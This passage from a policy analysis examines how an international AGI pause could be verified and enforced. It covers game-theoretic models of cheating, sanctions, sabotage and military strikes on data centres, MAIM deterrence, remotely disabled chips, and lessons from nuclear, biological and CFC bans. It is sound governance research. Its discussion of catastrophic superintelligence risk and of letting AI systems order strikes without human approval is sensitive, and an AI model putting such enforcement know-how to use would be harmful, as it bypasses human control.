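Gan also counts cheating as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes that level after 12 months. But if the leader waits until month 36 and restarts as planned, it still finishes the takeoff period first, at about month 40. The follower would therefore benefit from cheating only if a temporary lead was useful in itself, perhaps for hacking or military planning.

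In the base case, the leader's temptation to cheat never determines how long the agreement lasts, because Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If growing compute shrinks that window too, and a year's secret progress is decisive, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. The game also assumes that inspectors never falsely report cheating, and it counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspections might expose. Both omissions make an agreement look easier than it would be. On the other hand, the game considers one review at a time, and countries that expect to keep dealing with each other may have more reason to cooperate.

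Greater danger gives countries more reason to pause, but it can also make the leader's threat to restart after cheating less believable. In the game, there is a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan uses the 80% from the simulation instead, the leader would rather go on waiting than restart after catching the follower cheating, because a race is likely to end badly. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until about six months of safety research have made the threat believable. The agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries only a 25% risk, countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts a few days. Governments that are very afraid of AGI may agree to a pause more easily, but they will need some response to cheating other than joining the race.

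### What this means for a five-year pause

Plan A's pause would run from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's base case. Under Gan's equations, after four years of growing compute the response window would be only about two months, and monitoring would be worth paying for only if it cost less than a third of the price Gan assumes.

However, Gan's pause begins earlier in the takeoff period than Plan A's, and the cheat can use its entire national programme. Under Plan A, a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had missed, which is partly why the AI Futures Project expects it to take more than a decade. The two estimates therefore conflict less than they appear to. A five-year pause is plausible if inspectors can deny a cheat nearly all of the growing supply of compute, and very hard to sustain if they can't.

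Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection each year, or schedule an earlier restart. Countries could also agree to limit chip production once the pause began. If they included these terms from the start, they would not have to renegotiate later, when each had more to gain by cheating.

### Why Washington and Beijing might join or refuse

A joint pause would preserve the American lead, so it should appeal to Washington more than stopping alone. But Trump has rejected slowing down, and blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who he says talk about things that won't happen. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Congress is divided and that major safety laws or global cooperation appear unlikely before a serious incident. If the president thinks the danger is small and the potential gains are large, a pause looks like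 a bad deal to him even if China complies.

The administration has been willing to talk, though. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither limits what anyone may build. A working channel could still help with a later agreement, since a government that finds signs of cheating needs a way to ask about them before restarting its own programme.

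Chinese officials say they want AI controlled, but they also want to catch up. Abiri quotes Xi telling senior party officials in April 2025 to master high-end chips and basic software, and to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

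The ministry sounded friendlier in December. When asked about Amodei's proposal for a global pause, spokeswoman Mao Ning called for a "global governance framework based on broad consensus" and prompt measures to stop AI getting out of control, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). She did not say whether China would join a pause. Her statement leaves room for negotiation, but it is also compatible with China refusing every limit on its own companies.

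China has an obvious reason to refuse a freeze, which would keep it in second place. Chinese officials may suspect that this is the purpose, especially while the United States restricts their access to chips. Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It also admits that a close race would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. A large American lead might give China more reason to settle, because a freeze would be better than falling further behind. But it might also convince China that any deal the United States then offered was a trap.

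Gan's model suggests that generous terms could help an agreement last. In the base case, each country expects an equal share of control if they race. If the leader expects 60%, the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat, so the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. If the follower expects 55%, it lasts until month 25.7. Negotiators can't easily change what a country expects from a race, but they could offset a weak position with benefits that China would lose by cheating, such as access to advanced AI for medicine and industry. Equal votes on when to end the pause would also make the pause look less like an American victory.

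### What could draw in other states

A pause would benefit every country that AGI might harm, including those that had not joined. A small state could therefore stay out and leave others to pay for inspections. Its companies might also profit while competitors elsewhere were held back, and would then lobby against joining.

A state outside an agreement can weaken it without trying to build AGI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that members might secretly move forbidden research there, and that even a few emigrating researchers could help a small programme a lot. Members would have to pay to monitor the state. New AI methods developed there could also reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

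The main incentive to join the proposed agreement is access to members' supervised computing centres for useful work such as medical research. The United States, China and other rich founding members would pay for most of the early monitoring and help poorer countries with the rest. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and members could ban imports of their AI services. To keep researchers from leaving, members would forbid their citizens from helping with banned work anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to take safer research jobs.

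These offers would probably work on countries that have few chips and no frontier company. Such a country gives up little by joining, and it could not easily replace the chips it would lose by staying out. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would be harder to persuade. An agreement needs their companies' cooperation to control the supply of chips, but a long halt could cost those companies a large share of their sales. They might want compensation, which the offers do not include.

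The hardest state to persuade would be one that already had many chips and believed it could build AGI before anyone stopped it. Shared computing centres would be little incentive for a government that expected to own AGI. The MIRI team says it is vital to bring in countries with large stocks of chips, and expects their dependence on trade with the United States or China to give the founders leverage. It also warns that the agreement could collapse if members doubted they could stop such a state, because those with enough hardware might leave and join the race.

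## What governments can do once they find a violator

In Gan's model, a government that catches a rival cheating can only restart its own AI programme and race. Real governments can also arrest the people involved, cut off their chips and money, break into their computers or bomb the building.

| Response | Who it can reach | How fast it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution at home | Companies and residents | Days to raid a site, often more than a year to reach a verdict | Developers leave before investigators arrive |
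| Extradition | People in a country willing to hand them over | Months to years | The host refuses and protects them openly |
| Denial of chips and services | Anyone who still depends on outside suppliers | Hours for cloud access, years for chips already delivered | Smuggling, and new rival suppliers |
| Sanctions and asset freezes | Companies, officials and states that need foreign trade | Days to impose, often years to change a policy | Lost trade and retaliation |
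| Sabotage | Projects that hackers or agents can get into | Hours to carry out, often months or years to prepare | Discovery, repair and retaliation |
| Military attack | Known sites, mainly in weaker states | Hours to days | Deaths and a wider war |

### Arrests, chips and money

Criminal law works well on companies because almost everything a company needs is within reach of the police and courts. Officers can seize its chips, courts can freeze its bank accounts, and its managers have families and careers to lose if they face long prison terms. Criminal law also works on individuals who live in the country, if investigators can find them.

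A government can make it a crime for its citizens to do banned AI work anywhere in the world, but its police cannot arrest them abroad without the host country's permission. Extradition usually requires a treaty, and the act must be a crime in both countries. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and China does not hand over its own citizens. Even from a friendly country, extradition can take years, and the police must first find the suspect; one defendant in the Super Micro case is still at large.

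An agreement would help by making the same work illegal in every member state. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft's notes suggest that members might also treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That would add to the stigma, but neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the court would struggle to get hold of suspects in either country.

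Suppose a company moves its researchers and model weights to a state that shelters them. Its former government can seize the data centres it left behind, prosecute anyone still in the country who helps it, and freeze its foreign accounts. The outcome then depends on the host country. A small country without a chip industry might expel the company once its banks and importers begin to suffer. If the host is a large country that wants AGI, the company in effect becomes part of a state programme.

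Denying services can work almost immediately. Anthropic cut off its customers as soon as it received the Commerce Secretary's letter in June 2026, and a cloud company could do the same to a suspect developer, but chips the developer already owns would keep running for years. Sanctions are also quick to impose, but a government that thinks AGI will secure its future may accept severe economic harm. The Security Council cannot impose sanctions on the United States, China or Russia, since each can veto them.

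### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Article XII sets out when members could use force. MIRI argues that states already act against grave threats to their security, and that the draft could prevent conflict by giving them other ways to stop a dangerous project. A closely related version on the book website spells out the conditions in more detail.

A member may act when it has credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking or about to break the limits in order to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or destroy its facilities. Members may still take these steps against a country that has left the agreement.

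The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and it must end once the threat is over. The attacker has to state publicly what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

The If Anyone Builds It version of the treaty requires less evidence than it might seem, because members must assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An unauthorised training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would count, although R1 was nowhere near superintelligence. The proportionality requirement should rule out an air strike over such a run, but the attacker first judges what is proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews that judgement afterwards. On the book's website, the council has 15 members and could condemn an attack by majority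 vote. In MIRI's November 2025 version, the United States and China must both agree, so the council probably could not condemn an attack by either of them.

The peaceful steps may also be too slow. An accused member has five days to explain itself. If the council then approves an inspection, the member has another 24 hours to let inspectors in. In those six days, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what it took to train GPT-4. The delay would matter little unless the project were close to building AGI. It would then matter a great deal, and governments would be tempted to call every case an emergency.

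The legal argument for Article XII is weak when the target has not joined the agreement, because members can waive some of their own rights by signing but cannot waive those of a country that never signed. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but training an AI model is not an armed attack, and nobody may know whether it would lead to one. The draft cites Article 51 and claims that the scale and speed of the danger may require acting early. MIRI also cites the council's power to authorise force under Chapter VII of the Charter. Authorisation would settle the question of legality, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

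### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because every state can expect this, none should think the attempt worth making.

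The proposal is partly a prediction that a frightened rival might well attack a data centre whatever anyone recommends, because data centres are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to make such attacks more predictable and less deadly, for instance by announcing how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

Longterm Wiki lists critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who worry that rivals cannot see each other's progress, that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage could escalate. Red lines are hard to draw because AI improves in small steps. A government that waits for proof that its rival is close to superintelligence may act too late, but acting on weak evidence may start a war over an ordinary AI system. If a government announced its escalation ladder, a rival would know what to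 expect, but officials would still have to decide when the rival had crossed a line.

*To MAIM or Not to MAIM* calls the proposal the best attempt so far at an international framework for AI deterrence, but argues that it has weaknesses when compared with nuclear deterrence. One difference is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state under MAIM has to strike in peacetime at a rival that has not attacked it and may have nuclear weapons.

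*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes what China's leaders would have to believe before bombing American data centres. They would need to know that the United States was about to build superintelligence, expect it to use superintelligence to overpower China, and accept the risk of nuclear war. It is hard to imagine them being confident of all this in time to act.

Supporters reply that states can begin with quieter methods. A hack that corrupts a training run or breaks a cooling system kills nobody and is easy to deny. But each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can fix, and after a few attacks a company would probably disconnect its most important computers from outside networks and vet its staff more carefully. Supporters also say that MAIM describes a situation that already exists and could give rivals a basis for inspections and cooperation. Providing that basis seems to be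 its most useful role, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to show rivals that it is doing nothing to provoke it.

### How much time destroying chips would gain

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models attacks on computing hardware and estimates that they would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In the model, no attack launched in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, and even destroying 90% of a country's existing chips changed the date surprisingly little.

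For example, suppose a country has one unit of computing power and its stock triples each year, so it would add two units in the coming year. If an attack destroys 90% of its current stock, it will still have 2.1 units a year later, compared with three without the attack. The table compares this with attacks on chip factories that cut the flow of new chips by 90%.

| What the attacker destroys | Computing power after one year, compared with no attack | After two years | Lag in computing power after two years |
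|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 70% | 90% | 1 month |
| Factories that make 90% of new chips | 40% | 20% | 18 months |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 25 months |

An attack on chip factories is most useful early, before developers have all the chips they need, but that is also when a government has the least evidence that the danger is real. In the full model, an attack on both chips and factories stays useful for longer, and destroying new data centres as they open causes the longest delays, though this amounts to a continuing war.

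A country that loses chips in an attack can also pool the ones that survive. Under the model's assumptions, it could give 90% of its remaining computing power to its leading company. If that company had held a quarter of the national total before, an attacker would have to destroy more than 72% of the country's chips to leave the company with less computing power than it started with. A smaller attack could speed up the project it was meant to stop, for example if a blockade of Taiwan frightened Washington into taking over the industry.

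China would find such a campaign harder than the United States would. It would have more targets to hit, and its forces are less able to fight far from home. Its developers also depend partly on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, so a strike on the factories that supply the United States would hurt them too.

Attacks would work much better if they enforced an agreement that already controlled the supply of chips, because a secret project could not easily replace its losses. Losing nine tenths of its hardware would set the project back by roughly two to six years at the rates of algorithmic progress used earlier. The attacker would still need to know where the chips were, and the project's staff might escape with the weights.

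### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Defenders of the raid credit it with years of delay, because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War ten years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq was only drifting towards a weapon in 1981, and that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a determined secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, who worked for Iraq's nuclear programme, said its staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the attack. If this is right, the raid blocked one route to a bomb but led Iraq to pursue another that was harder to detect.

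Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that made Iranian uranium centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant around the end of 2009. American officials later estimated that it set back Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics think the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The operation did not start a war, but the worm spread to computers around the world. Researchers analysed it, and Iran learned what had happened.

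The clearest success was at al-Kibar in Syria, where Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in September 2007. Syria did not rebuild it or retaliate. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than a decade, which allowed President Assad to deny that there had been a reactor. Syria had also relied on North Korean help and had little expertise of its own to rebuild with.

Iran's nuclear program was already advanced when Israel and then the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. American aircraft dropped their largest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". An early American intelligence assessment said the program had been delayed by a few months, and the Pentagon later said by up to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again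 within months. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

People still disagree about whether the 2025 attacks made Iran's leaders more determined to have a bomb. The attacks gave them a stronger reason to want one, but also fresh proof that their enemies could find and hit their sites. There is less dispute that the attacks led to a loss of inspections, which would seriously damage an AI agreement too. Model weights are far easier to move than uranium, so a project that expected an attack could move its most valuable work before its building was destroyed.

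None of the countries attacked in these four cases had nuclear weapons, and the attackers had much stronger air forces. The cases provide a fair amount of evidence about what might happen to a secret AI project in a moderately powerful state, but very little about one in China or the United States.

### Data centres that a rival can shut down

The AI Futures Project has a proposal for that harder case. The organization considers a collapse of the Plan A deal more likely than a successful secret project. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one contributor estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then. Because compute would grow under the plan, any new race would be much faster.

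The project therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal begins. Daniel Kokotajlo explained two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips could require one from the United States in the same way. In case someone found a way round the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its in a country within American reach, such as Canada.

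If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips rather than let a rival have them. The economic damage would be enormous, but neither country would have to fire missiles at the other's territory. Both would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, since the plan does not affect their older chips.

The host countries might not cooperate. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as strategically convenient, although such countries have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that a country with no AI industry might welcome jobs, part ownership and a say in how AI develops. Some government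 would probably accept, but its voters and neighbours might object to its hosting a target for attack.

Forethought doubts that the destruction would happen fast enough to stop an intelligence explosion that lasted only days. A violator could secretly disable the codes, copy its weights to another site and fly in troops to defend its data centres. A third AI power would make enforcement harder. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it could reach.

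Forethought worries most that leaders would hesitate to destroy a rival's data centres for fear of retaliation, as under nuclear deterrence. To prevent rapid rebuilding, a government would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, which could make up most of the physical economy by the late 2030s. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under the plan, it would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both countries lost everything except their older chips.

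A government might also carry out the threat of destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal* points out that each country would be giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy. An unstable president could use that power, as could a country that expected to suffer less because it depended less on AI. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the only sign of an intelligence explosion might be a disagreement among experts, and the plan has no agreed procedure for settling one. One of the plan's designers replied that a better procedure would be welcome, but that transparency and the threat of destruction would still be much better than having neither.

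Forethought suggests overcoming hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable but false alarms far more dangerous. Most alarms could be false if violations were rare, as in the earlier calculation. Detectors inside fully transparent data centres should be much more accurate than a search for hidden projects, but they would need to be almost perfect before either government could sensibly let them start the bombing.

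## How earlier bans on dangerous technologies fared

Bans on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and gene-edited babies have all been violated. Some violators hid their work for nearly two decades, while a journalist exposed the gene editing within weeks of the first births. The consequences depended largely on whether the violator was a government.

### Nuclear weapons

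The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to If Anyone Builds It. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so their nuclear weapons do not break the treaty.

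*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None of them got a bomb while still a member. But inspectors missed most of the secret work, because their job was mainly to check the sites that governments had declared.

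Routine inspections did not expose the secret enrichment programmes in Iraq, Iran or Libya. Iraq hid its large programme for about ten years, until it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council sent inspectors to find and dismantle it. Iran began secret enrichment work around 1985, and an exile group revealed its main plant in 2002. Iran then faced years of sanctions, agreed to a deal in 2015 and came under the attacks described earlier. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts.

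Allison and Herzog (2025) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* how the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access in countries that accept it. No state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant under the protocol, but probably few have tried.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992, the IAEA found that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted, according to the Arms Control Association's *More Than A Decade of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Tensions*. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, North Korea announced on January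 10, 2003, that it would leave the NPT the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It tested its first bomb in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

Inspectors caught North Korea cheating 14 years before its first nuclear test. Other governments failed to stop the program in that time, partly because North Korea could have shelled Seoul if they had attacked.

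Withdrawal is another weakness. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that they mostly set out how a member may leave, but not when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Iran could be the next country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Iran as being at a crossroads over whether to stay. Five months earlier, the treaty's review conference had ended in deadlock over Iran, according to Goodman (2026) in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*.

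### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention at about the time it began a new programme that used genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

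The programme grew to include five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them under the cover of a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the programme's full size became known only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. An earlier warning came in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected weapons work, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no inspector had the right to visit the site and check.

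The defectors did not end the programme quickly. The United States and Britain pressed Moscow in private. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered the work to stop. An agreement to let the three countries visit each other's sites broke down within a few years. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again claimed that the programme was purely defensive, and Zilinskas thinks parts of it may survive.

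This case is discouraging for any plan that relies on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Even if it averaged only 10,000, one known senior defector in the first 17 years is one per 170,000 person-years. The earlier calculation for a hidden AI project used a pessimistic figure of one report per 1,000 person-years. Many of the Soviet staff did not know what their work was for, and those who did could rarely travel abroad, but a state hiding an AI project could impose similar conditions.

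The lack of inspections may also have made the violation bigger. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg conclude in their history of the programme that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly believed the United States was still making one, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), and inspectors in America might have reassured them. More than 50 years after the convention opened, its members are still negotiating over verification, and their next review conference is in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

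### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exceptions. Rich countries paid much of the cost of phasing out CFCs in poorer ones, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

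In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that one of these gases, CFC-11, was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

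In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the increase in annual CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40–60% of the global rise. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal production equipment and began prosecutions. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their level before 2012, and the extra gas had probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

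The violators operated for about five years before anyone noticed and for little more than a year after that. Scientists outside China could detect the violations because the gas drifted across the border, whereas an AI training run leaves no such trace in the air. The Chinese government also had little reason to protect a few foam makers, whose customers could buy legal alternatives at a slightly higher price.

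### Gene-edited babies

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, and the resulting person can pass the changes on to children. Chinese guidelines forbade researchers to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but the guidelines carried no criminal penalty. From 2017, the biophysicist He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. One couple had twin girls in the autumn of 2018.

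MIT Technology Review revealed the project on November 25, 2018, after a reporter found it in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui announced the births in an online video the same day. Several American scientists had known of the plan, but none had stopped it or made it public. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. By then, another woman had given birth to a third edited child.

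China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, with a prison term of up to seven years. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none explicitly allowed it. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called the plan premature. No further births from edited embryos had come to light by late 2025. But by then American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, and several scientific societies had called for a ten-year moratorium.

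He Jiankui wanted recognition, so he would have had to reveal his work eventually. But a company that secretly built AGI could use it to make money or do research without telling anyone.

### How AGI compares

| Technology | Visible physical needs | Who could do it | Reward for cheating | Ease of copying | Harm from one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Reactors or enrichment plants | Perhaps a few dozen states | Protection from attack, and prestige | Hard, since every bomb needs scarce material | Up to millions of deaths if used |
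| Biological weapons | Laboratories that look civilian | Most states and some groups | Limited military value | Fairly easy, since germs multiply | From a few deaths to a pandemic |
| CFC-11 | Small factories, but the gas shows up in the air | Thousands of companies | Slightly cheaper foam | Easy | Tiny |
| Germline editing | A laboratory and a fertility clinic | Many laboratories and clinics | Fame and fees | Fairly easy, since the methods are public | A few children and their descendants |
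| AGI | Large data centres today, possibly far less later | A few companies and states today, more as algorithms improve | Possibly great wealth and military dominance | Very easy for anyone who has the weights and enough chips | Possibly everyone, though people dispute this |

AGI looks most like nuclear weapons in its physical requirements, at least for now. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that checking large clusters of AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear inspections if governments first develop secure ways to inspect chips and set up at least a partial inspection system. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

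The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Spies at Los Alamos helped, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and make their own plutonium. A thief who copied AGI would have the finished product, though not the hardware to run it at scale.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight features and finds that AI would be harder to restrict on most of them. Its main reason is that military and commercial AI are the same technology, so a country cannot give up one and keep the other. It adds that countries gain prestige by leading in AI, whereas chemical and biological weapons bring disgrace. The comparison is one author's judgement.

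*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. It argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China might similarly reject an AI freeze that left it in second place.

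The five features also leave out whether the violator is a private party or a government. Private violators made the CFC-11 and edited the embryos, and the Chinese government stopped most of them within about a year of their exposure. North Korea and the Soviet Union broke their own promises, and exposure alone did not stop either government. These cases fit the earlier conclusion that regulation can stop a company much more reliably than a state, though four cases are too few to prove it.

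Abiri argues that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology constrained bad actors and gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. The nuclear record partly supports this, since inspections and export controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to get. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear counterexample. The Biological Weapons Convention did not visibly constrain it, and the United States had already given up its own biological weapons.

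### When a handful of violators is too many

Each tonne of CFC-11 does a little damage, so a ban that prevents 95% of emissions prevents roughly 95% of the harm. CFC-11 emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The illegal increase after 2012 was less than 4% of that, and the Montreal Protocol remained a great success.

The NPT is also arguably a success despite its failures. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Six of the seven NPT members that pursued the bomb still do not have one, as far as anyone knows. Each new nuclear power makes war more dangerous, but other countries can deter it, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

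If a single uncontrolled AGI could kill or disempower everyone, stopping six violators out of seven would be a complete failure. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point about superintelligence, arguing that it would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war even if only one country outside the treaty built it. Governments would also have no chance to improve their methods after a failure, whereas the IAEA was able to improve its methods after Iraq. Allison and Herzog note that improvements in nuclear detection have tended to come in bursts after a crisis.

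A temporary pause has a lower standard to meet than a permanent ban, because it only has to delay the technology. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb 21 years after joining the NPT, and a delay that long would be more than enough for a pause meant to last ten years.

### Technologies that people chose not to build

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked promising, and argues that restraint is more common than most people think. States have started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban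 them by treaty had failed. The Soviet Union also cancelled an early version of the internet.

Maas thinks that people undercount abandoned technologies because weapons that were never built are less well known than those that were. Some abandoned ideas may have left no public record. Historians may also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, when officials gave it up because of a treaty, public pressure or fear of the risks.

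Maas calls the survey preliminary and says many cases need more study. The reasons for restraint were often cost, bureaucratic infighting or doubt that the technology would work. Those reasons would not do much to delay AGI if developers expected it to be useful and close. Some entries are also weak evidence of restraint. For example, weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it.

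The survey shows that restraint happens but not how often, because nobody has counted the promising technologies that people went on to build. Maas also accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. An atomic-powered aircraft would have earned nothing until engineers finished it, and one government could cancel it. AI companies earn money from each new model on the way to AGI, and no single institution controls the field.

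### Whether states give up what they value

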